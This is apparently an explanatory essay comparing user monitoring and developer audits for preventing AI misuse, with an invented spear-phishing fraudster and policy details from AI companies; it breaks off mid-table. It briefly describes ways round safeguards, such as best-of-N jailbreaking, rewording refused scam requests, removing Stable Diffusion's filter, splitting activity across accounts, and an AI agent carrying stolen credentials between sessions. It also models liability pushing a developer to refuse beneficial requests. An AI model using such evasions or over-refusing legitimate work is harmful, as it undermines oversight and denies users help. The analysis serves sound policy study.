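# Monitoring Users or Auditing Developers: Two Strategies for Preventing AI Misuse

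## What are the two strategies, and where does each one act?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. Fraudsters use language models to write scam messages, people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and governments use AI to track and persecute minorities. Companies and lawmakers have two main strategies for preventing misuse. User monitoring targets the person who gives the system its instructions. The provider checks who its customers are, records what they do, and bans offenders or reports them to the authorities. The other strategy places legal duties on the companies that build AI systems or put them to use, and has independent examiners audit whether the companies meet those duties.

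Definitions of misuse differ. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and limit themselves to cases that most would condemn. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, defines misuse as use that departs from the provider's evident purpose for the system. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ over a government that buys face-recognition software to track a minority, because the government intends harm while using the software for roughly what it is for.

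### Developers, deployers and users

A developer trains an AI model, a deployer uses the model in a product or in its own work, and a user gives the resulting system instructions. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, the chatbot built on them (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). A bank that rents a GPT model to answer its customers' questions is only a deployer.

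Developers, deployers and users each see only part of this chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while deployers adapt it to the settings where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Users know best what they want the system to do, which is a problem for preventing misuse because dishonest users have good reason to hide their purpose.

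Much also depends on how the developer releases the model. In a closed service, the model stays on the company's computers and users reach it through a website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), so every request passes through the company's systems. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer seeing how they use it. Built-in safeguards are also easier to remove. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

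### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell use the term "misuse chain" for the steps between a person's intention and the harm. The person first needs the capability, which means an AI system that can do the job and whatever else the job takes, such as the ingredients of a poison or a stock of believable social media accounts. The person then acts, and the result reaches the victims, perhaps by email, and harms them. Afterwards, other people respond by punishing the culprit or changing the rules. An intervention can therefore modify capabilities, mitigate the harm or respond to it.

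Developer duties act mostly at the capability step. A law can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and developers can filter the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause harm through misuse in a given setting. An auditor can examine a safety case before the system has any users. Duties that apply only after harm occurs can also affect earlier steps in the chain. US law lets credit-card holders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell observe that this gives banks a reason to invest in security.

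User monitoring also acts at the capability step, when the provider decides who gets access. It acts again during the misuse, and during the response, when investigators want records. Neither strategy does much between the misuse and the response, while the message travels to the victim. Other companies run the spam filters and payment checks that work at that stage.

The further a step is from the harm, the less anyone knows about what the user intends, which is why Anderljung and Hazell call restrictions on capabilities a blunt tool. They still want such restrictions where later steps offer little help. Poisons are one such case, because arresting a poisoner afterwards is much less useful than preventing access to the poison. In 2021, two researchers reversed the scoring in a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of over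 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

To weigh such cases they propose a formula, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Written out, it multiplies four ratios:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of harmless uses wrongly caught) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

If the product is above 1, the measure prevents harm worth more than the value it destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles one fraudulent request for every 1,000 honest ones, and that a fraud does 500 times as much harm as an honest request does good. A filter blocks 60% of the frauds and, by mistake, 2% of the honest requests. The product is 0.001 × 500 × 30 × 1, or 15, so the filter is worth having. It also blocks about 33 honest requests for every fraudulent one, and the people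 affected by these false positives may still object to the filter despite its net benefit.

### One fraudster, step by step

Martin, an invented fraudster, plans to write to bookkeepers at small firms, pose as one of their suppliers, and ask them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. This is spear phishing, the sending of scam messages tailored to their targets, and it used to take a lot of work. As early as 2018, researchers built a program that sent tailored phishing tweets much faster than a person could. Anderljung and Hazell report that in the researchers' small experiment, about as many recipients clicked as when a person wrote the tweets.

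Before Martin appears, the developer has trained its model to refuse to write scams, and an outside auditor may have tested how well the refusals hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". The auditor will never hear of Martin, so the audit can protect people from him only if it leads the company to fix a weak refusal before he arrives.

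When Martin signs up, the provider runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, verifying his identity and comparing it with lists of known scammers. If he is on a list, he can't open an account. A first-time fraudster passes, and one with stolen identity documents might too. But if Martin passes under his own name, everything he does on the service is linked to that name.

A scammer asks a model outright for a scam letter, and it refuses. He then asks for a polite note from a supplier whose bank details have changed. Honest businesses send such notes all the time. Curl and Rozenshtein make the same point about phishing emails and marketing copy, which draw on the same ability. Anderljung and Hazell expect that making a model unable to write phishing emails would noticeably hinder its use for marketing copy.

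Any one of Martin's letters looks innocent, but three hundred in an evening, each from a different supplier, look suspicious. To notice the pattern, the provider needs a log, which is a stored record of prompts and answers. A classifier, a program that labels requests or accounts as probably harmful or harmless, can then check the whole evening's activity and pass the account to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is convinced, the provider bans Martin. The ban stops him from generating more letters there, but he still has the ones he copied and can try another provider or an open-weight model.

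Some of the bookkeepers pay. The police come to the provider with a warrant and ask which account produced the text. They can find the account in the log and the name from the identity check, and each record is much less useful without the other. An auditor who visits the following year might pick this account out of a sample and ask why it stayed open through three hundred letters. That could help against the next fraudster, but it won't recover the bookkeepers' money.

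### Why the strategies compete

A country can use both strategies, but they burden different people. An identity check takes up honest users' time and reduces their privacy. Testing and audits cost the developer money, which Curl and Rozenshtein expect it to pass on to consumers. Where legal action against the offender begins only after the harm, the victim bears the loss first and has to recover it through legal processes that may be slow and expensive.

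Blame is even harder to divide. A principle of tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, puts liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein think that for intentional misuse this may well be the user, who chose to do it. Yet Martin may be abroad and anonymous, while a developer can fix a model's refusals for every customer at once. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses the common question of why the law should not simply regulate malicious uses, and argues in part that acting on the developer will often be more effective and efficient. A company has a stake in the answer because sharing the blame with Martin would make it a defendant rather than a witness.

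The strategies also draw on the same political attention. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, and they suspect that politicians may prefer one prominent "AI bill" to several narrow ones. Legislators who have just criminalized a kind of deepfake or passed an audit law may feel that they have dealt with misuse, though it would be hard to prove that either kind of law crowds out the other.

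The conflict is sometimes direct, most clearly over stored data. Many business customers want zero data retention, often because of privacy obligations. This is a promise that the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after serving a request. If Martin uses an account with that promise, reviewers can't compare his three hundred letters because the provider no longer has them. Auditors also have nothing to sample to find out what the provider missed. Live filters still check requests as they pass, but only one at a time.

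In 2026 two leading developers took opposite approaches. From June 9, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Automated systems scan the stored data, and a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after it has been flagged.

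OpenAI took the opposite approach in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately, and that serious misuse may show only across several. Its solution, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. Software searches the content for patterns and sends OpenAI the category and severity of an alert, without the text. In Martin's case, OpenAI would learn that the account's activity looked like fraud and could act on it, but its staff could not read the letters unless the customer shared them.

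Anthropic then softened its rule after business customers objected, Willing (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which covers models released as late as November 2026, keeps 30-day retention as the default. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption while the company introduces a system that can hold the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

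### Who is regulated and who is watched

OpenAI makes an exception to its promise. The law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero retention. Here the duty falls on the company, which examines the user. The party a rule binds can therefore differ from the party being watched, and every combination of the two exists in real rules.

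| | The company or its product is watched | The user is watched |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule binds the company** | California's SB 53: AI developers must report safety incidents and keep to their own safety frameworks | Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed): chatbot operators must step in when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone |
| **The rule binds the user** | The US Space Force's 2023 pause: the force barred generative AI from its own work over worries about the tools' security | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act: publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent is a crime |

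Curl and Rozenshtein discuss all of these except the Canadian bill. The Space Force pause fits least well, because it is an organisation's order to itself and concerns security more than misuse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act extends beyond its cell, because it also requires online platforms to remove such images when notified.

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, shows how a duty on a company can require it to monitor its users. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or a plan to kill or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Suicidal users aren't misusing the chatbot, but the same mechanism covers them and users who threaten others. To detect these statements, the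 operator has to use a program that scans every conversation.

It is less clear whether the police would then receive more reports. The Government of Canada (2026) says that companies will have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis, which requires them to disclose their policy. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, predicts that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor users more and pass more conversations to the police. That forecast is reasonable, but nobody can check it while the bill is only a proposal.

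*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer breaches its duty of care if it could detect a pattern of harm but does not look for it. Yet this obligation to know "is also a form of power over the user", because detection requires closer observation. The paper discusses emotional dependency and delusion, but the same reasoning applies to fraud. It also distinguishes a system designed to protect privacy, which legitimately limits what the developer must know, from one designed to keep the developer ignorant. Zero data retention could be either, depending on why a company offers it.

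Some duties involve hardly any monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that under the EU's AI Act, the main duty deployers of high-risk systems have concerning misuse is to ensure that the systems are used according to their instructions. A developer can also monitor only what passes through its own servers. Many developers already claim to monitor what other companies do with their models, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), but many of the duties a law might place on them would be impractical for open models. Once Martin has downloaded his copy of an open-weight model, the developer has no log to search and no account to close, though a law can still require the developer to test the model before publishing it.

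## Who argues for targeting users, and who for targeting developers?

### "Regulate use, not development"

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law should punish people who do harm with AI and leave the building of models alone. The article appeared on the website of a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes someone who attacks a person with one but has no special regime for how manufacturers make them. Perault also cites the history of computing, in which governments prosecuted people who committed crimes with computers, but no single law governed how to build one, and the protocols behind websites and email developed just as freely. In Perault's view, existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI, because fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. Duties on developers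 don't change whether the fraudster is liable, but they cost money, and a startup can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as a large company can. Perault concludes that governments should enforce the laws they have, train prosecutors to build cases involving AI, and pass new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs.

This history is selective. Governments also regulate how medicines are made and how banks and nuclear plants are run, so the argument depends on what AI most resembles. A hammer maker has no control over a hammer after selling it, but OpenAI handles every request that a fraudster like Martin sends to ChatGPT and could refuse to write his three-hundredth letter. The analogy fits open-weight models better, because their developers can't control the copies people have downloaded.

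Prosecution also depends on finding the offender, and for some harms it comes too late. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or happens quickly, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They add that preventive rules require lawmakers to predict the harm and may cover too much, which is a fair point in Perault's favour. The worry about startups is easier to address, because a law can exempt small companies.

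Perault asks for better prosecution and doesn't mention identity checks or logs. A country could follow all of the essay's advice without any provider looking at Martin's account.

### What the model can't see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a different reason not to concentrate on the model. They argue that whether a text does harm usually depends on how someone uses it. The model has only the information the user provides, and a dishonest user won't disclose a harmful purpose. A model therefore can't prevent misuse without refusing a great deal of legitimate work, so the main defences have to be elsewhere.

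Their first example is phishing, where the malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. Martin's letters carry a bank account number instead of a link, but nothing in them shows whose account it is. The same problem arises in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about bioengineering in general, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can request accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the impact of false information.

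They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nude images, because that inconveniences honest users far less than blocking all emails would.

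This correction weakens their general claim. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, then the lack of context doesn't settle where defences belong. The answer depends on how much the refusal burdens honest users. That burden varies from one misuse to another, and Anderljung and Hazell's formula is meant to weigh it. In a direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) similarly argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where it is used.

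Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on safe models, and so propose that the law require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They consider it much easier to identify a malicious account afterwards than to judge a single request, partly because a reviewer may by then have the attack itself as evidence.

They also want outsiders to lead red teaming, which means attacking or abusing a system to learn what it can do. Developers have a reason not to look for dangerous uses themselves. If a developer found that its model was useful for hacking and had no way to prevent that use, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

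### A few companies with deep pockets

The case for targeting developers starts with their small number. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten US companies at the frontier of AI, where systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. A regulator can inspect ten companies but not everyone with an account. These companies can also afford precautions and take them before anyone uses their systems. If some harms happen too fast or are too permanent for punishment to help, the companies should have the duty to prevent them.

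Ball and Ramakrishnan support regulating developers, but they object to the usual approach of regulating models. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and required their developers to plan against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to the computing time it spent on each answer. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Some risks also don't come from a model's properties. For example, a spy might steal a secret algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

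Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject regulating uses of AI as the first resort. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or other services. They argue that an employer might have needed this paperwork just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules could discourage companies from adopting AI and would do little about dangers that arise during training, which users have no good way to detect.

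That example is weak evidence against Perault. HB 1709 concerned discrimination, and it required every sizeable business that used AI for such decisions to follow certain procedures. Perault uses "regulating use" to mean punishing people who break the law. An honest employer can obey a law against fraud, for example, without writing an assessment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation instead, in which the size of a company's AI effort determines whether the law applies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would answer for its conduct as a whole, much as a bank does. The lightest version would require it to disclose dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Stricter versions might require a chief risk officer or independent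 safety auditors, and the strictest would resemble the oversight of nuclear plants. This design spares startups, which addresses much of Perault's complaint. It could also cover how a company monitors its users, because that is part of the company's conduct.

A developer might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that with so few firms involved, such splitting would be obvious. They have only a partial solution if smaller developers' models become capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon. They would still regulate the frontier companies, but for everyone else they admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

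Their argument is also narrower than it may seem, because they set aside identity fraud and child sexual abuse material as already illegal and concentrate on new dangers from the most advanced systems. Leicht, who also favours regulating the companies that build AI, accepts in *AI Is Not A Product* that some scams will happen and some crimes will become easier as a result. Leicht adds that autonomous AI agents blur the line between user and developer, since nobody may have ordered what an agent does. This matters less for misuse than for accidents, because misuse by definition involves someone who intended harm, though agents could make that intention harder to prove.

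### Two yardsticks from law and economics

Perault writes mainly about fraud, civil rights violations and intimate images, while Ball and Ramakrishnan write about biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Applying the same criteria to both kinds of crime makes it easier to compare their positions fairly.

The law sometimes holds people responsible for wrongs that others commit. In the early twentieth century, US courts held dance hall owners liable when bands they hired played copyrighted songs without permission. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when such liability makes sense, using examples such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable, and an AI developer's position under them differs sharply between fraud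 and a rare catastrophic attack.

| Kraakman's condition | Fraud | A rare catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Action against the wrongdoer isn't enough | Partly true: police catch some fraudsters, but others work anonymously from abroad | True: no sentence reverses mass deaths, and some attackers expect to die |
| The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act | Partly true: scandals hurt a developer, but the victims are often not its customers | True: a developer can lose only what it owns, and the harm may be far larger |
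| The gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably | Mostly false: the letters look honest, and a fraudster can use another model or write them himself | True only while the dangerous ability is confined to a few well-guarded models |
| Liability leads to prevention at a reasonable cost | Doubtful: a filter strict enough to stop fraud also stops ordinary business letters | More plausible: fewer honest users need the dangerous help, though some biologists do |

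Companies may dispute the condition about incentives, since they ban fraudsters without any law requiring it. Courts and legislatures have long made a similar assumption about online platforms, but *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) treats it as speculation. The problem of reliability is harder to solve because it depends on what other companies release. If misusers can easily switch to an equally capable open-weight model, a careful developer protects few victims, though it still protects its own reputation.

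Liability can also make a developer too careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fraudulent letter a model writes does $100,000 of harm, which the developer must pay for. An honest letter is worth $20 to society, of which the developer collects $1. The developer refuses any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fraudulent, because above that level the expected damages exceed its $1. Refusing is better for society only above about 1 in 5,000, where the expected harm exceeds the full $20. The developer therefore refuses requests between those two levels, even though writing those letters would do more good than harm on average.

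Kraakman's conditions concern whether a developer should answer for its users' crimes at all. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of making a company careful: liability, which makes it pay after harm occurs, and regulation, which sets safety rules beforehand. Shavell analysed accidents, but the comparison still applies because the developer is usually careless at worst, even though Martin intends the harm. The choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors.

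Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than the authorities do, because each company can then choose its own precautions. Developers probably know more than any regulator about how fraudsters use their services. Their advantage is less clear for biological attacks, since governments have intelligence about weapons and terrorists that companies lack.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. A large developer could easily compensate a few bookkeepers' firms, but a catastrophe could cost more than all its assets. The threat of damages would therefore give it too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which is an argument for regulation.

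Liability also fails when the company is unlikely to face a lawsuit. This is the main weakness in fraud cases, because the victim has only a letter and may never learn which model wrote it. Many losses are also too small to justify going to court, and Curl and Rozenshtein raise this problem for AI harms in general. Investigators would search much harder after a catastrophe, but an attacker who used an open-weight model on a private computer might leave little evidence.

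The last factor, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts do no work until someone is harmed. Frequent fraud, however, would bring many cases to court. Inspecting ten frontier companies would be cheap by comparison, so cost is a weak argument against using regulation to prevent catastrophic attacks.

Together, Shavell's factors support safety rules for developers against catastrophic attacks. They give a weaker case for making developers pay for fraud, because a fraudulent letter is so difficult to trace. Using a formal model, Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining safety regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies sometimes escape paying for harm.

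### The civil-liberties objection

A duty to prevent misuse can become a duty to identify every user. People ask chatbots legal questions about illnesses, debts and political opinions, and an identity check attaches their names to those questions. Some of them will stop asking, and people without the right documents may lose access. Since only a small share of users misuse chatbots, most of the people restricted by a universal check have done nothing wrong.

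Ball and Ramakrishnan share part of this concern. They think a world full of dangerous models might call for strict rules on who may possess and use them, but warn that such rules "would pose serious risks to personal liberty". They also doubt that the rules would work without close international cooperation. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2019) sees promise in enlisting companies as enforcers when regulators are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A company that bans a user both investigates the case and decides it, and the user may never see the evidence.

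Supporters of identity checks can reply that providers don't have to check everyone. Under tiered access, a provider asks for identification only from users who want its riskiest capabilities, such as detailed help with pathogens. This reply works well for catastrophic misuse, but the objection still mostly holds for fraud. A fraudster needs only the ordinary ability to write a polite letter, so a check aimed at fraud would have to cover almost everyone. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how many people such checks deter or exclude.

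### Resilience as the neglected defence

Some of Martin's bookkeepers could have saved their money by phoning the supplier on a number they already had. A bank could have compared the name on the invoice with the name on the account. These defences work equally well whether Martin used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all, and nobody has to read his conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument for email scanners and blacklists of malicious web addresses, which they consider the best defences against phishing.

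Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalise this idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society can't rely only on aligning models (training them to behave as intended) or on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want a broad range of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

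*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already made the charge of neglect in 2024, observing that work on the risks of advanced AI concentrated on modifying what systems can do and urging more attention to adaptation as a complement. Interest has since grown. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out a government research programme on resilience, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI risks and how well it can cope and adapt. But research programmes and indicators don't protect anyone until banks, hospitals and power companies change what they do. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the accompanying risks.

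One objection to resilience is that it puts the burden on the wrong people. Bookkeepers and banks have to do the extra checking, while developers keep the profits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences of this kind "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but see no legal way to make them. A tax on large developers could fund such defences, though it would not reward careful companies over careless ones.

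Resilience also has limits. A society can't absorb a deadly pandemic the way a firm absorbs a stolen payment, and better ventilation or faster vaccines take years to put in place. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", although they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. Requiring developers to guard the most dangerous abilities can provide some of that time. If dangerous models spread anyway, Ball and Ramakrishnan favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and they expect the defenders to need frontier models themselves.

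## How do AI companies identify, log and ban users?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish rules for checking, monitoring and removing users. In the example of Martin, the provider verified every new customer's identity and compared it with a list of known scammers. Neither company's published rules require these checks for every new customer. Most people can use ChatGPT or Claude without showing identification, but automated systems scan what they all write.

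### Sign-up and identity checks

At sign-up, a provider typically collects an email address, an estimate of the user's location and, for a paid plan, payment details, but none of these proves who the user is. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for a ban.

OpenAI added a stronger check for some business customers in April 2025. To use certain advanced models through the API, organisations had to submit a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research firm Forrester, suggested that one likely motive was to connect a real person to any prompt that got past the safeguards, such as a request for help with terrorism. Forrester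 also expected the check to keep out developers from "rogue" countries and protect OpenAI's models from theft, so preventing misuse was probably only part of the purpose.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for verification before a customer uses certain products, features or programs, as well as certain models. For a business check, the customer supplies the organisation's legal name, its address and, on request, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. For an identity check, a person photographs a physical government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Some services require both checks, while advertisers need only the business one. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, but OpenAI won't give further details of the decision and its staff can't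 override it. OpenAI also "occasionally" asks ordinary users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and it allows no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

Anthropic's privacy policy, updated on July 8, 2026, allows the company to ask some users for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the requests applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that they gave these users a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026).

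The company's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes a wider policy than the spokesperson's statement, which covers only one use of the check. Users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons, so someone whose account Anthropic has never flagged may still face the check. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme for security researchers always have to verify their identity.

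Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and stores the IDs and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can view these records through Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or use them to train its models.

### Scanning requests and linking accounts

The simplest scan examines one request at a time and needs only the text of the request and the answer. Anthropic runs live classifiers of this kind on all traffic, even from customers whose conversations it doesn't store. OpenAI tells customers that if a request looks like part of a cyberattack, a safety system may block it, slow it down or send it to a different model, and that the model may still refuse to help if the request gets through.

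Patterns across requests show up only in stored conversations, and OpenAI warns that some users probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across several accounts.

If Martin divided his three hundred letters among ten accounts, each account might look like it belonged to a busy office. To connect them, the provider would need something the accounts share, such as a payment card, a device or an identity document. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. One operation the company reported in September 2026 targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent in that operation delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

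Linking activity over time can also protect the customer. Someone who steals a company's login details operates under that company's name and payment record, so an identity check done months earlier won't detect them. A sudden change in how the account is used may be the only sign of the theft.

Companies have good reason not to publish every signal they use, since a complete list would help people avoid detection. So outsiders can learn what kinds of data a provider needs, but not exactly how it decides that two accounts are linked.

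### Retention and human review

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers its "Mythos-class" models. Claude Mythos is available only to approved customers, while the generally available Claude Fable is the same underlying model with additional safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. As of November 2026, the rule applied to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Anthropic says the rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, whose conversations the company already stored.

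Anthropic expected customers with zero data retention to dislike the rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt one too.

Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days. The system then deletes it automatically, unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Only approved reviewers can open a stored conversation, and they can't stop a tamper-proof log from recording each time they do. The log discourages snooping only if someone other than the reviewers reads it. Eligible organisations can get their own access logs and encrypt their data with keys they control.

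Human reviewers confirm real misuse and dismiss false positives. But many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, told Anthropic that only their own employees could do this review. Law firms, for example, hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that few people are allowed to see.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened as a public beta in November 2026. As Pogorelec describes it, the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for patterns across requests. When the systems find one, they create an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. Anthropic calls this alert a "Safety Case", but it is unrelated to the safety cases that developers write before releasing a model. Amazon runs the monitoring itself on its Bedrock platform,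 as does Google where it manages the service.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also learns of each alert and can act on it. Anthropic says its alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". This arrangement suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password. But if a company's managers were running a fraud, the alert would go to the people responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible.

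### Warnings, bans and appeals

Anthropic may first warn a user whose prompts appear to break its rules. For API customers, it bases warnings on how much violating activity it sees across the entire account, so a deployer whose app serves thousands of people through one account may get a warning because of what a few of them do. Repeated violations can lead to a ban. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even when some members' own accounts are in good standing.

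A banned user can appeal by logging in to the disabled account and filling out a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team then looks into why the account was disabled. Members of an organisation on hold can request a review in the same way, but a user who disputes a warning has to send an email. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

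The company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal, which is the concentration of power that Van Loo warned about. OpenAI doesn't keep the conversations of business customers with zero data retention, so a customer that appeals has to investigate using its own records. It can choose to give OpenAI the relevant ones as evidence that the activity was legitimate.

### Investigating offenders and sharing what they did

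A company can ban an account without knowing who was using it or whether the same person has others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how a specialist team handles these cases. The team gets its leads from automated detection, the company's enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. It studies what the person was doing and, "where the evidence allows", works out who they are. It then bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve the classifiers. Investigators need the conversations and account details, and often information from outside the company, such as a victim's report.

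Anthropic must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, but it has a good deal of discretion over other findings, which it shares with governments, intelligence partners and the public when it considers them relevant. It has stricter rules for identity documents, which it says it shares only with its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires otherwise. Police who wanted Martin's name would therefore need a court order or something similar, and if Anthropic had never asked him for an ID, they might get only an email address and payment details.

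### Tiered access for security work

Security researchers often need the same help as criminals. To check whether a flaw in a program is dangerous, for example, a researcher may have to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. A filter that blocks exploits stops both groups. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer tiered access, which relaxes some safeguards for people who have shown who they are and what work they do.

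Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 6, 2026, when the company replaced it with three. OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary use. In the table, penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Some of the conditions |
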